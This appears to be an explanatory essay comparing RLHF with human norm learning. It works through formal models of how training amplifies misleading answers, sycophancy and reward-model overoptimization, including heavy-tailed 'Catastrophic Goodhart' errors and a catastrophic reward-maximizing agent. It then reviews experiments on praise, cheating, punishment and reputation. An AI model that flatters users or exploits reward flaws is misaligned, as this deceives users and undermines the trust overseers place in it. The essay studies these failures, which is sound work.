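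Suppose only two answers are possible, an honest one and a misleading one. The misleading answer starts with a probability of 1% and scores 3 points higher. With β = 1, its odds rise from 1:99 to e³:99, or about 20:99, which is a probability of 17%. With β = 0.5, its odds are multiplied by e⁶, about 403, and its probability rises to 80%.

The KL penalty stops the rise. At β = 1, going from 1% to 17% raises the average score by 0.48 and the penalty by 0.33. Going on to 30% would raise the score by another 0.39 but the penalty by another 0.45.

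| Misleading answer's probability before training | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 3.9% |
| 1% | 17% | 80% |
| 10% | 69% | 98% |

A lead of 3 points means that, under the reward model, raters would choose the misleading answer 95% of the time, so the deception has to be very convincing. But a weaker penalty can make up for a smaller lead. If raters would choose the misleading answer only 62% of the time, its lead is half a point, and with β = 0.1 its probability still rises from 1% to 60%.

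These figures assume that training reaches the optimum and can set the probability of each answer independently. A real network uses the same parameters for all its answers, and developers stop training at some point, so the formula predicts the direction of change better than its size.

Ordinary testing could easily miss the problem. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs. Two have a probability of 49% each and true acceptability of 0.9 and 0.6, and the reward model ranks them correctly. The third has a probability of 2% and an acceptability of 0.4, but a spurious feature gives it the highest score. Someone who checked a few typical outputs would conclude that the reward model works. Average acceptability is 0.74 before training and falls to 0.4 as the penalty goes to zero.

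### How a preference for agreement grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, apply the same solution to prompts in which the user has a false belief. Let *q* be the probability that the starting policy agrees with the user. Let *m*₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over agreeing answers, and *m*₀ the average over answers that correct the user. The probability of agreement then changes by

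$$\frac{q\,(1-q)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

With the honest answer's score set to zero, this formula gives an increase of 0.01 × 0.99 × (20.1 − 1)/1.19, or about 0.16, for the misleading answer above, which matches its rise from 1% to 17%.

Whether agreement increases or decreases depends on whether agreeing or correcting answers have the higher exponential average. When the penalty is strong, this is the kind with the higher average score, but under a weak penalty a few agreeing answers with exceptionally high scores can increase agreement even if correcting answers score higher on average.

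Shapira and colleagues point out that *q*(1 − *q*) is close to zero when the starting policy is confident about the facts, which they say effectively eliminates the amplification. Whether it does depends on the scores. In the example, *q*(1 − *q*) is only 0.0099, but a 3-point lead in score still produces a rise of 16 percentage points.

Optimization cannot create the lead, so it must come from the reward model, and Shapira and colleagues trace it to the raters. They measure rater bias as the average log-odds that raters choose an agreeing answer over a correcting one. This differs from counting the pairs in which most raters prefer agreement. Suppose raters favour the agreeing answer by 60 to 40 in nine pairs out of ten, and favour the correction by 99 to 1 in the tenth. The log-odds are 0.41 in each of the nine and −4.6 in the tenth. The average is slightly negative, so the learned scores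 favour correction. A few errors that nearly every rater rejects can therefore outweigh a widespread mild preference for agreement, at least when the penalty is strong.

Raters may favour agreement because they find it kinder or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if shared mistakes matter most, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. They have not tested this, but it complicates the case against anonymous raters. A stranger rating how a chatbot handled someone's mistaken belief has less at stake than the person who holds it, and a friend who is told "you're wrong" is in the same position as that person.

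Public reward models scored agreeing answers higher on average than correcting answers on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Selecting high-scoring answers made a model more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others. So optimizing for approval can teach a model to correct users rather than flatter them when raters reward correction.

The theory assumes unlimited preference data and exact optimization. It also suggests a fix, subtracting just enough from the score of every answer that endorses a false belief to cancel that answer's advantage, which is 3 points in the two-answer example. But this fix needs a reliable detector of agreement, and a policy trained against a detector can learn to exploit the detector's errors too.

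### Picking the best of many noisy scores

Reward models also make errors that favour no particular kind of answer. A common way to use a reward model, called best-of-*n*, is to sample *n* answers and keep the one with the highest score. Suppose that each score is the answer's true quality plus an error, and that quality and error are independent and normally distributed. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that the expected quality of an answer with score *s*, with both averages set to zero, is

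$$\mathbb{E}[\text{quality} \mid s] = s \cdot \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality})+\operatorname{Var}(\text{error})}$$

If true quality and rating error have equal variances, half of the apparent gain is error. When both variances are 1, the highest-rated of 100 answers has an average score of 3.5 but an average true quality of about 1.8. A perfect judge would pick an answer with a quality of 2.5 on average. Employers who hire the most impressive of 100 interviewees are disappointed for the same reason.

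True quality rises slowly with more attempts. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives the standard result that the largest of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution is at most √(2 log *n*) on average, and close to that for large *n*. The best of 10,000 answers has a true quality of about 2.7, compared with 1.8 for the best of 100, and in both cases half of the apparent gain is error.

Noise of this kind makes the score too high, but Gao and colleagues note that quality still rises as the score does, so the declines in quality measured in experiments must have another cause. They suspect the main cause is that optimization produces answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training examples, the reward model may keep rewarding length long after it has stopped helping.

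A small change to the model is enough to produce a decline. Suppose the score ranks honest answers perfectly, and their quality has a standard normal distribution, but 1% of sampled answers contain a trick that beats every honest score. These answers have quality 0, the average for honest answers. The chance of drawing at least one of them is 10% with 10 samples and 63% with 100. The expected quality of the chosen answer is 1.4 with 10 samples, peaks at about 1.5 with a little over 20, and falls to 0.9 with 100.

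*Whether or Where?* (2026) proves that this shape is general. If average quality rises with the score up to some point and falls beyond it, then once one more sample stops helping, no further sample will help. A developer could in principle stop at the peak, but finding it requires a measure of quality other than the reward model. Averaging over easy and hard prompts can also produce several peaks.

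Collecting more comparisons before training helps less than one might hope. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a model with independent, normally distributed qualities, the true gain is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2\rho M)\}}$$

where σ is the spread of quality among answers, *K* the allowed KL divergence, *M* the number of comparisons and ρ the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once *K* exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting policy cannot raise this limit. Data runs into diminishing returns as well. If 2ρM is 10,000, doubling the limit that the data set takes about 10¹⁶. The proof assumes that comparing some answers reveals nothing about the quality of the rest, whereas a reward model exists to generalize. Even so, the same square-root-of-a-logarithm form fitted their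 tests with neural reward models closely.

Collecting fresh ratings during training can also reduce overoptimization. Gao and colleagues calculate the effect of retraining the reward model at *k* equally spaced stages. Under simplifying assumptions, final quality rises by an amount proportional to log *k*, so going from one stage to two helps as much as going from two to four. The gain comes entirely from reducing the errors that appear as the policy starts to produce outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on, and the loss from noise stays the same. In a controlled test, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) also found that overoptimization tended to shrink over successive rounds, with diminishing gains.

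### When errors have heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the KL penalty can fail completely when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme value falls off more slowly than any exponential, as with financial returns. Normally distributed errors, by contrast, are almost never enormous. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

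Suppose the chance of an error greater than *t* is 1/t³. Answers with errors above 1,000 are then one in a billion. A policy that gives such answers 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average score by about 15 points, with a KL divergence from the starting policy of only about 0.15. Giving answers with errors above a million once in 100,000 times also adds about 15 points, but with a divergence of about 0.0003. The average score can therefore rise without limit while the divergence shrinks towards zero and the quality of the answers stays the same. If the errors were normally distributed with variance 1, giving answers with errors above 1,000 1% of the time would require a divergence of about 5,000.

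The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. An algorithm that learns from its own samples can't reinforce an answer it never produces. Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models and found scores that looked light-tailed. They searched one of the models for strings of text with unusually high scores. Using the best string 1% of the time would have raised the average score by about 0.02 and produced a divergence of more than 13.

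Light-tailed errors are safe in this theory only if they are independent of quality. In that case, weakening the penalty leads to ever better answers, provided quality has no upper limit. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, but still depend on it. Quality has a standard normal distribution. The reward model scores very good and very bad answers exactly, but makes errors with a standard deviation of 2 on middling ones. About one answer in a billion deserves a score above 6, while roughly one in a thousand is a middling answer that gets such a score by mistake. Selecting for very high scores therefore finds mediocre answers that the reward model has overrated. Kwa and colleagues think that some dependence of this kind explains the overoptimization observed in practice, and that the KL penalty alone can't explain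 why RLHF works as well as it does.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces the KL penalty with one based on Rényi divergence, which more heavily penalizes raising the probability of very rare answers. This prevents the score from being inflated without limit for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that any such restriction limits the damage without repairing the reward model. It also notes that some recent large-scale training, including work with rule-based rewards for reasoning, has dropped the KL penalty.

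The most pessimistic result concerns extremely capable agents. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies an agent that knows its environment and perfectly maximizes a fixed, imperfect reward for outcomes. Under the paper's conditions, this agent does worse than one acting at random, because a random agent lacks the competence to do serious harm. Designing a reward good enough to avoid this would take an impractical amount of information about what people want. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount is safe and produces valuable outcomes. One of the conditions is that almost all outcomes of pursuing an arbitrary goal are bad. The result therefore applies more to an agent running an electricity grid, an example from the paper, than to a chatbot whose reward depends only on its text.

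### Whether people face the same arithmetic

A person who adjusts a story to please an audience is also selecting on a noisy score. If true quality and error have equal variances, error makes up half of the apparent gain after 10 attempts, just as it does after 10,000. But true quality rises to only about 1.1 after 10 attempts, compared with 2.7 after 10,000. The risk of finding a rare trick is also lower with fewer attempts. Someone who tries ten variants has about a 10% chance of finding a trick that turns up 1% of the time, while a policy that samples thousands of answers is almost certain to find it.

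People can learn tricks from others, though. Salespeople learn scripts that others refined on thousands of customers, and children hear plenty of compliments before they give any. A language model learns from the same material in pretraining. The starting probability of flattery may therefore be well above 1% for both people and models, and the table shows the effect of a higher starting probability.

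Having many approvers helps if they make different mistakes. If four approvers make independent errors, each with the same variance as quality, averaging their judgments cuts the error variance to a quarter, and error's share of the apparent gain falls from half to 20%. But if half of each approver's error variance comes from a weakness they all share, such as a liking for praise, that share is 38% with four approvers, and adding more cannot bring it below 33%. Reward models pool many raters' choices, so the same benefit and limit apply to them.

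A clearer difference between friends and a reward model is that friends can respond to what they notice. If the approver grows wary and the misleading answer's lead falls from 3 points to 1, its probability after training with β = 1 is 2.7% instead of 17%. Memory and the prospect of future dealings can also lower this probability. If the learner expects to lose 2.7 points later for misleading somebody, as in the builder's case, the lead shrinks to 0.3 points and the probability is 1.3%, close to where it started.

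Both calculations assume that approvers notice. People do flatter one another, which suggests that *p* is often low or that the people being flattered don't mind. Someone who suspects a compliment is insincere may still enjoy it and not want to end the relationship, in which case even a high *p* doesn't deter flattery.

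## Experiments on praise, punishment and norms

Formal models of approval assume that a learner wants it and does more of whatever earns it. Experimenters can test this by giving some participants praise, a prize or an angry face, giving others something different or nothing, and comparing what the groups do next. The approver is usually a stranger and the session is usually short, so the experiments are closer to RLHF than family life is in those two respects.

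### When rewards weaken a motive

In 1973 Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett tested 51 nursery-school children who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens. One group agreed to draw in return for a "Good Player" certificate. A second group received the same certificate as a surprise after drawing, and a third drew and got nothing. A week or two later, teachers put the pens out during free play, with no certificate on offer. The children who had drawn for a certificate spent about 9% of their time drawing, compared with 17% for those who got nothing and 18% for those who got the surprise.

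Since the surprise certificate did no harm, the damage must have come from drawing in order to get one. Perhaps the children came to see drawing as something to do for a prize. Psychologists say that such a reward undermines intrinsic motivation, the wish to do something for its own sake.

Many later experiments found the same effect. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, a review of reward learning and behavioural therapy, cites Edward Deci and colleagues' meta-analysis of 128 studies, in which prizes and payments reduced how much people later did the rewarded activity by choice, more so in children than in college students. Praise tended to have the opposite effect, though less in children than in students. The review also cites 65 data sets from people with intellectual and developmental disabilities, in which the average effect of rewards did not differ from zero.

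*When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?* points out that nearly all this research used simple tasks such as puzzles and drawing. The early experimenters also deliberately chose activities that participants already enjoyed. The research is therefore a weak guide to how children learn honesty or table manners, which many have to learn against their inclinations.

Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Altruistic Tendencies in 20-Month-Olds*, tested whether rewards make toddlers less likely to help. An adult at a desk dropped a pen or a paper ball and strained to reach it, and a toddler could hand it back. The adult gave some toddlers a cube that worked a jingling machine, saying "For this, you get a cube." The adult thanked and praised others, and took the object from the rest without a word. Once a toddler had helped five times, the adult stopped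 giving cubes or praise. An assistant also brought in musical toys, so toddlers now had to leave a game to help.

Each group had 12 toddlers. Toddlers who had been met with silence helped on 89% of the later trials, those who had been praised on 81%, and those who had earned cubes on only 53%.

The toddlers who received cubes fell well below the silent group in helping. If the cubes had simply reinforced helping, these toddlers should have started out at least as helpful as the silent group and then drifted back to its level. In RLHF, if training continued with every answer earning the same score, the best policy would be the starting model. Removing the reward could therefore undo what training had added, but nothing in the RLHF objective would make the model less helpful than it was at the start.

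A toddler who has earned five cubes may just be disappointed not to get a sixth. Each toddler was tested in a single session, so the experiment can't distinguish disappointment from a lasting loss of interest in helping. The experiment also doesn't show that praise is harmless, because the groups were so small that the 8-point gap between praise and silence could be due to chance.

A larger experiment found a similar pattern in sharing. Ulber, Hamann and Tomasello (2016), in *Extrinsic Rewards Diminish Costly Sharing in 3-Year-Olds*, gave 96 children a material reward, praise or a neutral response for sharing equally. The children who received the material reward were later less willing to give something up to even out an unfair division. This held whether the children had worked together for the goods, received them as a windfall, or could divide them without the other child having a say.

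The evidence on helping itself is more limited. *Las recompensas extrínsecas y las tendencias altruistas* (Zapata, 2024), a student thesis, repeated the task with four-year-olds, and none of the rewarded children stopped helping. But only two toddlers stopped completely in the original study, so this is a weak test of whether rewards made children help less often. Small studies of very young children can also mislead. A 2007 experiment found that infants preferred a character who helped another up a hill to one who got in the way. According to PsyPost's *Are babies moral blank slates?*, 37 laboratories tested 567 babies and found no such preference, although some earlier replications had succeeded.

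### Praise for the act and praise for the child

Joan Grusec and Erica Redler varied the wording of praise in an experiment published in 1980. Children won marbles in a game and gave some to poor children. An adult told some children that giving had been a nice and helpful thing to do, and told others that they were nice and helpful people. Eight-year-olds praised for their character were more generous afterwards, including in new situations about two weeks later. Both kinds of praise worked among ten-year-olds, while neither had a lasting effect among five-year-olds.

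One explanation that fits the ages is that "You are a helpful person" applies to situations that have nothing to do with marbles, while praise for giving marbles away does not obviously extend that far. Ten-year-olds may conclude from the praise alone that they are helpful people, and five-year-olds may not yet think of character as lasting.

Praising the person can also do harm. UC San Diego's *Kids Praised for Being Smart Are More Likely to Cheat* describes an experiment that Li Zhao and colleagues reported in 2017, with 150 three-year-olds and 150 five-year-olds in eastern China. The children played a guessing game with hidden number cards. The researcher told some of them that they were smart, told others that they had done well this time, and gave the rest no praise. The researcher then got the children to promise not to cheat and left the room for a minute while a hidden camera ran.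 According to Education Week (2017), 60% of the children called smart peeked, compared with 41% of those praised for their performance and 40% of those who got no praise. If the groups were equal in size, the gap of about 20 points has a margin of error of roughly 14 points either way, so the effect is probably real but could be much smaller or larger.

University of Wollongong's *Telling a young child they are ‘smart’ seems like a good idea* describes a similar study of 210 children aged 5 and 6 in China. After the children succeeded at an easy counting task, an adult gave one of several explanations for their success, or none. The children then took a harder test with a time limit. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Wie ein Lob unter Druck setzen kann* reports that a crib sheet lay nearby. Using it or working past the time limit counted as cheating.

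| What the adult said about the child's success | Share who cheated on the next test |
|---|---|
| The child was smart | 64.3% |
| The child was lucky | 38.1% |
| The child worked hard | 35.7% |
| The task was easy | 21.4% |
| Nothing | 35.7% |

These percentages match groups of 42 children, so the difference between "smart" and "worked hard" is 27 children versus 15. The children who heard no explanation were in a separate experiment, which makes them a less reliable baseline.

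In the 2017 results, praise for doing well raised peeking by only one percentage point, which does not fit a simple incentive account. Such praise gives a child a reason to want another success, so it should have made cheating more tempting too. Zhao's explanation is that children told they are smart feel pressure to live up to it, even if that takes cheating.

The same idea could explain Grusec and Redler's result, because children can live up to "helpful" by helping, but to live up to "smart" they have to get answers right. The Wollongong article also mentions research in which telling children that classmates called them "a good kid" reduced cheating. To test the idea directly, researchers would have to give both labels before the same game.

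In RLHF, a rater judges one answer, so the feedback is more like "you did well this time" than "you're so smart". The experiments with children therefore don't give much reason to expect RLHF to produce cheating. The formal models give a better reason, which doesn't depend on the policy having a self-image to protect.

Older children also protect the label of being able. In *Effects of Ability and Effort Praise on Children's Failure Attribution*, Xing, Gao and colleagues (2018) gave 103 fifth graders praise for ability, praise for effort or no praise, and then had them fail at a task. Those praised for ability were more likely to blame the failure on something other than their ability. They also did more self-handicapping, which means claiming or creating obstacles that would excuse a poor result.

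Praise can lower other people's opinion of the recipient. In *You did incredibly well!*, children compared a student who had received modest praise from a teacher with one who had received none. About three-quarters thought the praised student was less smart, and about as many thought the praised student had worked harder. They seem to have reasoned that teachers praise students they expect little from. This reversal cannot happen when a policy learns from a reward model, because a higher score always counts in an answer's favour.

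### Norms that children learn by watching

Children also learn norms when nobody rewards them for complying. Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008) showed two- and three-year-olds how to play a simple game. A puppet then joined in and made a move that broke the rules. Children protested, criticized the puppet or tried to teach it the right way, and the three-year-olds did so more explicitly. In control conditions, the puppet made the same move where it broke no rule, and children reacted this way less often. This shows that they were objecting to a mistake and not just to an odd movement.

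An adult had taught the children the game and played it with them, so they knew there was a right way to play. Marco Schmidt and colleagues removed this clue in a 2016 experiment. Three-year-olds saw an adult do something once, without any word or gesture to suggest a rule. Some still objected when a puppet later did it differently, so they had invented a norm from a single act. A learner who depended on approval would have been slower to make that mistake, because nobody had yet approved or disapproved of anything.

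These results don't show that children are born looking for rules, because by the age of three they have heard "not like that" many times. Heyes could reply that this taught them to expect rules. Earlier approval and disapproval may have taught children how to learn norms, even where they did not teach the particular norm.

The protests suggest that the children had learned a norm and not just a habit, because they tried to make somebody else comply as well as copying the adult themselves. Researchers could test whether a language model trained on contractors' sample answers also does more than copy. They would show the model another assistant that breaks the pattern in those answers, and see whether the model objects without being asked for an opinion.

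### Adults learning an unfamiliar custom

In *Benefits of social vs. non-social feedback on learning and generosity*, Colombo, Stankevicius and Seriès (2014) tested whether adults learn a norm better from faces than from symbols. Students in Edinburgh imagined eating at restaurants in an unfamiliar country. In each round they learned whether the service had been good, saw the bill and chose a tip. Half then saw a photograph of a happy or angry face, and the other half saw a tick or a cross. The feedback was noisy. In a typical block of 40 rounds, after good service, a tip that met the hidden norm got a positive response 80% of the time and a lower tip got one 20% of the time.

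The money was imaginary, but the student who best combined learning the norm with saving money won £20. The norm changed from block to block. A second experiment with new students included a norm well below what people normally tip in Britain.

| Experiment | Hidden norm | Average tip, both groups | Extra tip from students who saw faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (39 students) | 23% | 14.8% | 1.0 points |
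| First | 50% | 22.9% | 4.9 points |
| First | 23% | 23.3% | 8.2 points |
| Second (40 students) | 23% | 19.8% | 7.2 points |
| Second | 7% | 17.9% | 1.8 points |
| Second | 23% | 21.9% | 2.9 points |
| Second | 50% | 31.2% | 10.6 points |

Students who saw faces tipped more in every block. When the norm was high, a bigger tip was usually also closer to it, so generosity could be mistaken for learning the norm. The two can be told apart when the norm was 7%, because students who saw faces then overtipped by more and so were further from the norm. Using a computer model, Colombo and colleagues attribute the difference to lower sensitivity to cost, meaning that students who saw faces behaved as though they minded the expense less.

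The effect is small. Whether students saw faces or symbols accounted for between 0.2% and 7% of the variation in tips. The statistical tests also treat the 40 tips in a block as if they came from 40 different people, which makes the results look more certain than they are. Counting the students who learned is safer. By Colombo and colleagues' criterion, 29 of the 40 who saw faces did, compared with 17 of the 39 who saw symbols. Many people can therefore learn a custom from an anonymous tick or cross, which is close to the feedback a policy gets, but more do so from a photograph of a stranger's face.

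The model of the Tipping Game uses a standard learning rule, in which an estimate *v* moves part of the way towards each new observation:

$$v_{\text{new}} = v_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,(\text{outcome} - v_{\text{old}})$$

Here α, between 0 and 1, is the learning rate. In the tipping model, *v* is how worthwhile a given tip seems, and the outcome combines the feedback with the cost. *Learning how to behave* (Hertz, 2021) used the same rule for learning without reward. In that study, *v* is the learner's estimate of how likely another player is to act in a certain way. The outcome is 1 if that player acts that way and 0 if they pass up the chance.

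Hertz recruited 276 adults online for a game in which four coloured squares moved around a grid collecting stars. A computer controlled the other three players. Anyone could give up a move to "zap" a player in the same row or column. For some participants, a zap put the target out of the game for three turns, and for others it gave the target a small bonus. The computer players either zapped or held back. Participants received a fixed fee, so fitting in earned them no extra money.

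Participants fitted in anyway, zapping more often among players who zapped, whether zaps did harm or good. After 70 turns they met new players with the opposite custom, and they adapted in every case but one. Those who had learned to attack others among attackers did not stop when they moved to a peaceful group.

Hertz's models suggest that people learn faster from what others do than from what others refrain from doing, and more readily attribute harmful acts to everyone in a group. With invented learning rates of 0.3 for attacks and 0.1 for restraint, one attack raises the estimated chance of another from 50% to 65%, and it takes three peaceful turns to bring it back below 50%.

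Revenge is another possible explanation, since participants among attackers could be attacked themselves. Hertz studied descriptive norms, which are what people in a group usually do. The computer players did not approve or disapprove of anyone for breaking the custom, so if a norm requires a group that upholds it, these participants learned only a local habit.

*How we learn social norms* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) divides norm learning into three stages: watching others, adjusting to their feedback, and internalizing the norm. Hertz's game covers watching and the Tipping Game covers feedback. Neither could show whether players internalized a norm, because each custom lasted only until the next block of the same session. Zhang and colleagues call for studies that follow learners over time. Such studies would also need a wider range of people than Edinburgh students and paid online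 volunteers.

### Punishment as a message

If approval and disapproval work as messages, a punishment should not have to hurt to be effective. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, found that people expect this. In the first of four experiments, people predicted that a harmless punishment that got its message across would work as well as a harmful one, and in some situations they preferred the harmless one. They also looked for the message behind a punishment and expected offenders to learn more when the message was easy to work out.

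Most of this evidence concerns what people think punishment does, and they could be wrong. To find out whether a stern word works as well as a fine, researchers would have to give real offenders one or the other and count how many reoffend.

Observers' existing opinions of the punisher also affect what they learn from a punishment. In *What people learn from punishment*, Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025) ran online experiments and modeled the inferences people made. They argue that some observers can learn a norm from a punishment while others conclude from the same punishment that the authority isn't legitimate, and that both groups may be reasoning correctly.

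As a simplified example, suppose that a fair authority punishes wrong acts 90% of the time and harmless acts 10% of the time, while a biased authority punishes both 90% of the time. Two observers each start out thinking that an act is 50% likely to be wrong. The trusting observer is 90% sure that the authority is fair, and the suspicious one is only 20% sure. After seeing the authority punish the act, the trusting observer is 83% sure that the act was wrong, and the suspicious one only 55%. Both also trust the authority less, with the trusting observer now 83% sure that it is fair and the suspicious one 12%. A standard reward model does not adjust for who is judging.

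### Discipline with reasons

Parents often explain their disapproval. The psychologist Martin Hoffman distinguished three kinds of discipline: power assertion, which relies on force or threats; love withdrawal, which relies on coldness; and induction, which means explaining why an act was wrong, especially how it affected somebody else. In a 1967 study of seventh graders, Hoffman and Herbert Saltzstein found that middle-class children whose mothers often used induction tended to show more advanced moral development, including stronger guilt over wrongdoing. Power assertion was associated with weaker moral development.

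These are correlations, and the influence may run the other way, since a child who already listens is easier to reason with. A 1969 laboratory experiment by Ross Parke helps a little. Parke sounded a buzzer when young schoolboys reached for attractive toys or just after they picked them up, and then left them alone with the toys. Without an explanation, the buzzer worked better if it sounded as the boy reached. When Parke also gave a reason, such as that the toys might break and could not be replaced, the boys resisted better and the timing mattered much less. This shows that a reason can change the effect of a punishment, at least for a few minutes, but not that the boys internalized a respect for other people's property.

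Joan Grusec and Jacqueline Goodnow argued in 1994 that no method of discipline is best for every child and every misdeed. They divided internalization into two steps, in which the child first perceives the parent's message accurately and then accepts it. Clear and consistent explanations help with perception. Acceptance depends more on whether the child finds the parent's reaction fair, cares about the parent and feels some ownership of the rule. A teenager can understand why a parent wants the music turned down and still reject the rule as unfair because a brother plays the drums.

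A preference label in RLHF reveals little about why a rater chose an answer, since a choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information. If a rater prefers answer A, which is more accurate, shorter and more polite than answer B, the label doesn't show which of these qualities mattered to the rater. Comparing thousands of answers can separate the qualities, but only if they vary independently. If the accurate answers in the data are always the polite ones, more comparisons of the same kind won't help, but a sentence of explanation from the rater would. Written constitutions and rubrics can supply some of this information, although a rule such as "prefer the more accurate answer" still leaves out whom an inaccurate answer would hurt.

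Grusec and Goodnow's second step, acceptance, has no obvious equivalent in RLHF, which changes the policy even if the model could argue well against the raters' verdict. A developer could ask a model whether it accepts a standard, but its answer may also be a product of training on raters' approval.

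## Experiments on relationships, reputation and flattery

Outside the laboratory, approval often comes from someone the learner knows, who may remember the learner's behaviour and tell others about it. RLHF has no counterpart to this. If people learn norms in large part through relationships and reputations, adding or removing these in an experiment should change behaviour substantially.

### Whose approval counts

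Young children are selective about whom they believe. Kathleen Corriveau and Paul Harris (2009) had two teachers give conflicting names for objects that children had never seen. One teacher worked at the child's own preschool and the other was a stranger. Children of three, four and five mostly believed the teacher they knew. Some of them then heard that teacher call ordinary things by the wrong names. The three-year-olds still trusted her almost as much as before, but the older children, especially the five-year-olds, trusted her less.

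These children were choosing whom to believe rather than whom to please, but approval can influence that choice too, even when it comes from strangers. In an experiment by Fusaro and Harris (2008), bystanders nodded and smiled at one speaker and frowned and shook their heads at another. Four-year-olds sided with the speaker the bystanders approved of.

Children also consider how freely someone gives praise. Mika Asaba and colleagues (2018) found that four- and five-year-olds treated praise as more informative when it came from a teacher who praised only good work than from one who praised everything. In RLHF, by contrast, the comparison itself removes indiscriminate praise, because a rater who has to choose between two answers can't praise both.

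In *Moral alchemy*, Magid and Schulz (2017) propose a deeper reason why the approver's identity matters. Caring about somebody includes caring about what they value, so love can give moral weight to things that had none. For example, nobody objects if a stranger snaps a Pog, a collectible disc popular with children in the 1990s, but a parent who snaps one in front of a child who adores Pogs has done something wrong.

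To test this, 214 adults rated statements online from 0 to 100 in 21 categories, ranging from harm to tidiness. They first gave their own views, then guessed the views of another person. Half thought of someone they loved and half of a casual acquaintance. Finally, they estimated how wrong most people would think it was to neglect various behaviours. The theory makes a prediction only for the categories where the other person cared more than the participant did. In those, the average wrongness rating was 61.0 among people thinking of a loved one and 57.4 among people thinking of an acquaintance. In the remaining categories the two groups hardly differed. A second experiment with about 265 adults used a scale from mere convention to morality and found a gap of 2.5 points.

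Magid and Schulz call these differences small. The main statistical tests also treat about 2,000 ratings from 214 people as if each came from a different person, which overstates the certainty. In both experiments, the difference went in the predicted direction in 16 of the 21 categories. If either direction were equally likely, a split at least that lopsided would occur about 3% of the time, so the effect is probably real. But nobody in these experiments praised or blamed anyone, and the participants never had to act.

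The effect therefore gives only weak support to the idea that anonymous raters are poor teachers. If the theory is right, they fail to teach only what particular people mind about, such as Pogs, and can still teach general norms such as the wrongness of killing.

### An audience

Engelmann, Herrmann and Tomasello (2012), in *Five-Year Olds, but Not Chimpanzees, Attempt to Manage Their Reputations*, gave children a reason to steal a sticker. Each child received four stickers for a sheet with five spaces, and a fifth sticker lay within reach on a sheet meant for another child. The experimenter then left the room. Some children were alone, while others had an unfamiliar child sitting 1.5 metres away who watched them while listening to an audiobook. In a separate helping task, children got a spare sticker that they could keep or leave for the next child.

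Fourteen chimpanzees faced a similar choice of whether to pull a rope, which moved food out of another chimpanzee's reach in one task and into reach in the helping task. A dominant male sometimes watched.

| | Stole, with a watcher | Stole, alone | Helped, with a watcher | Helped, alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year-olds | 4% | 24% | 28% | 11% |
| Chimpanzees | 20% | 23% | 34% | 36% |

Each condition had 24 children, and the evidence is stronger for stealing (p = 0.02) than for helping (p = 0.07). Both tests were one-tailed, meaning they counted only differences in the predicted direction. Doubling the p-values to allow for differences in either direction gives 0.04 and 0.14.

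About three-quarters of the time, children who were alone still left the star where it was, so being watched explains only part of their honesty. They may also have internalized the norm, or they may have expected the experimenter to count the stickers.

Engelmann and colleagues chose an unfamiliar child as the watcher to rule out fear of adults and loyalty to friends. But the watchers came from the same day-care centre, so a child who stole might have met the watcher again the next morning. The experiment therefore can't separate immediate embarrassment from worry about what the watcher would say later, and only the worry depends on reputation.

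A picture of eyes can't remember anything or tell anyone, so it can help separate the effect of feeling watched from the effect of real consequences for reputation. Melissa Bateson and colleagues (2006) put pictures above an honesty box for hot drinks in a university coffee room, alternating eyes and flowers each week. People paid nearly three times as much in the weeks with eyes. The study covered only one room over ten weeks, but other studies seemed to support its result. *Early Reputation Management* reports that even three-year-olds were more generous after exposure to eyes.

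Later meta-analyses weakened the finding. Daniel Nettle and colleagues (2013) pooled experiments in which one person divides money with a passive stranger, and found that images of eyes made people more likely to give something but did not raise the average gift. Stefanie Northover and colleagues (2017) then found no reliable increase in either. The evidence that eyes reduce bad behaviour is stronger. Keith Dear and colleagues (2019) pooled 15 experiments on offences such as littering and theft, and found that eyes cut the risk of such behaviour by about 35%.

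The children Engelmann studied showed the same pattern, with a clearer effect on stealing than on helping. A reminder of other people may be enough to deter some misconduct, but generosity seems to require an observer who could respond to it.

### A record that follows the player

Milinski, Semmann and Krambeck (2002), in *Reputation helps solve the ‘tragedy of the commons’*, tested the effect of reputation directly. They had 114 students play two games in groups of six, using partitions and pseudonyms to keep the players anonymous to one another.

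In the contribution game, each player could put 2.50 marks into a pool. The experimenters doubled the pool and split it six ways. A contribution therefore gave the group 5 marks but returned only 0.83 to the player who made it, so a selfish player would keep the money. In the helping game, a player could give up 2.50 marks so that another player gained 4. The recipient could never help that player in return, but players could see how a potential recipient had behaved in both games before deciding whether to help.

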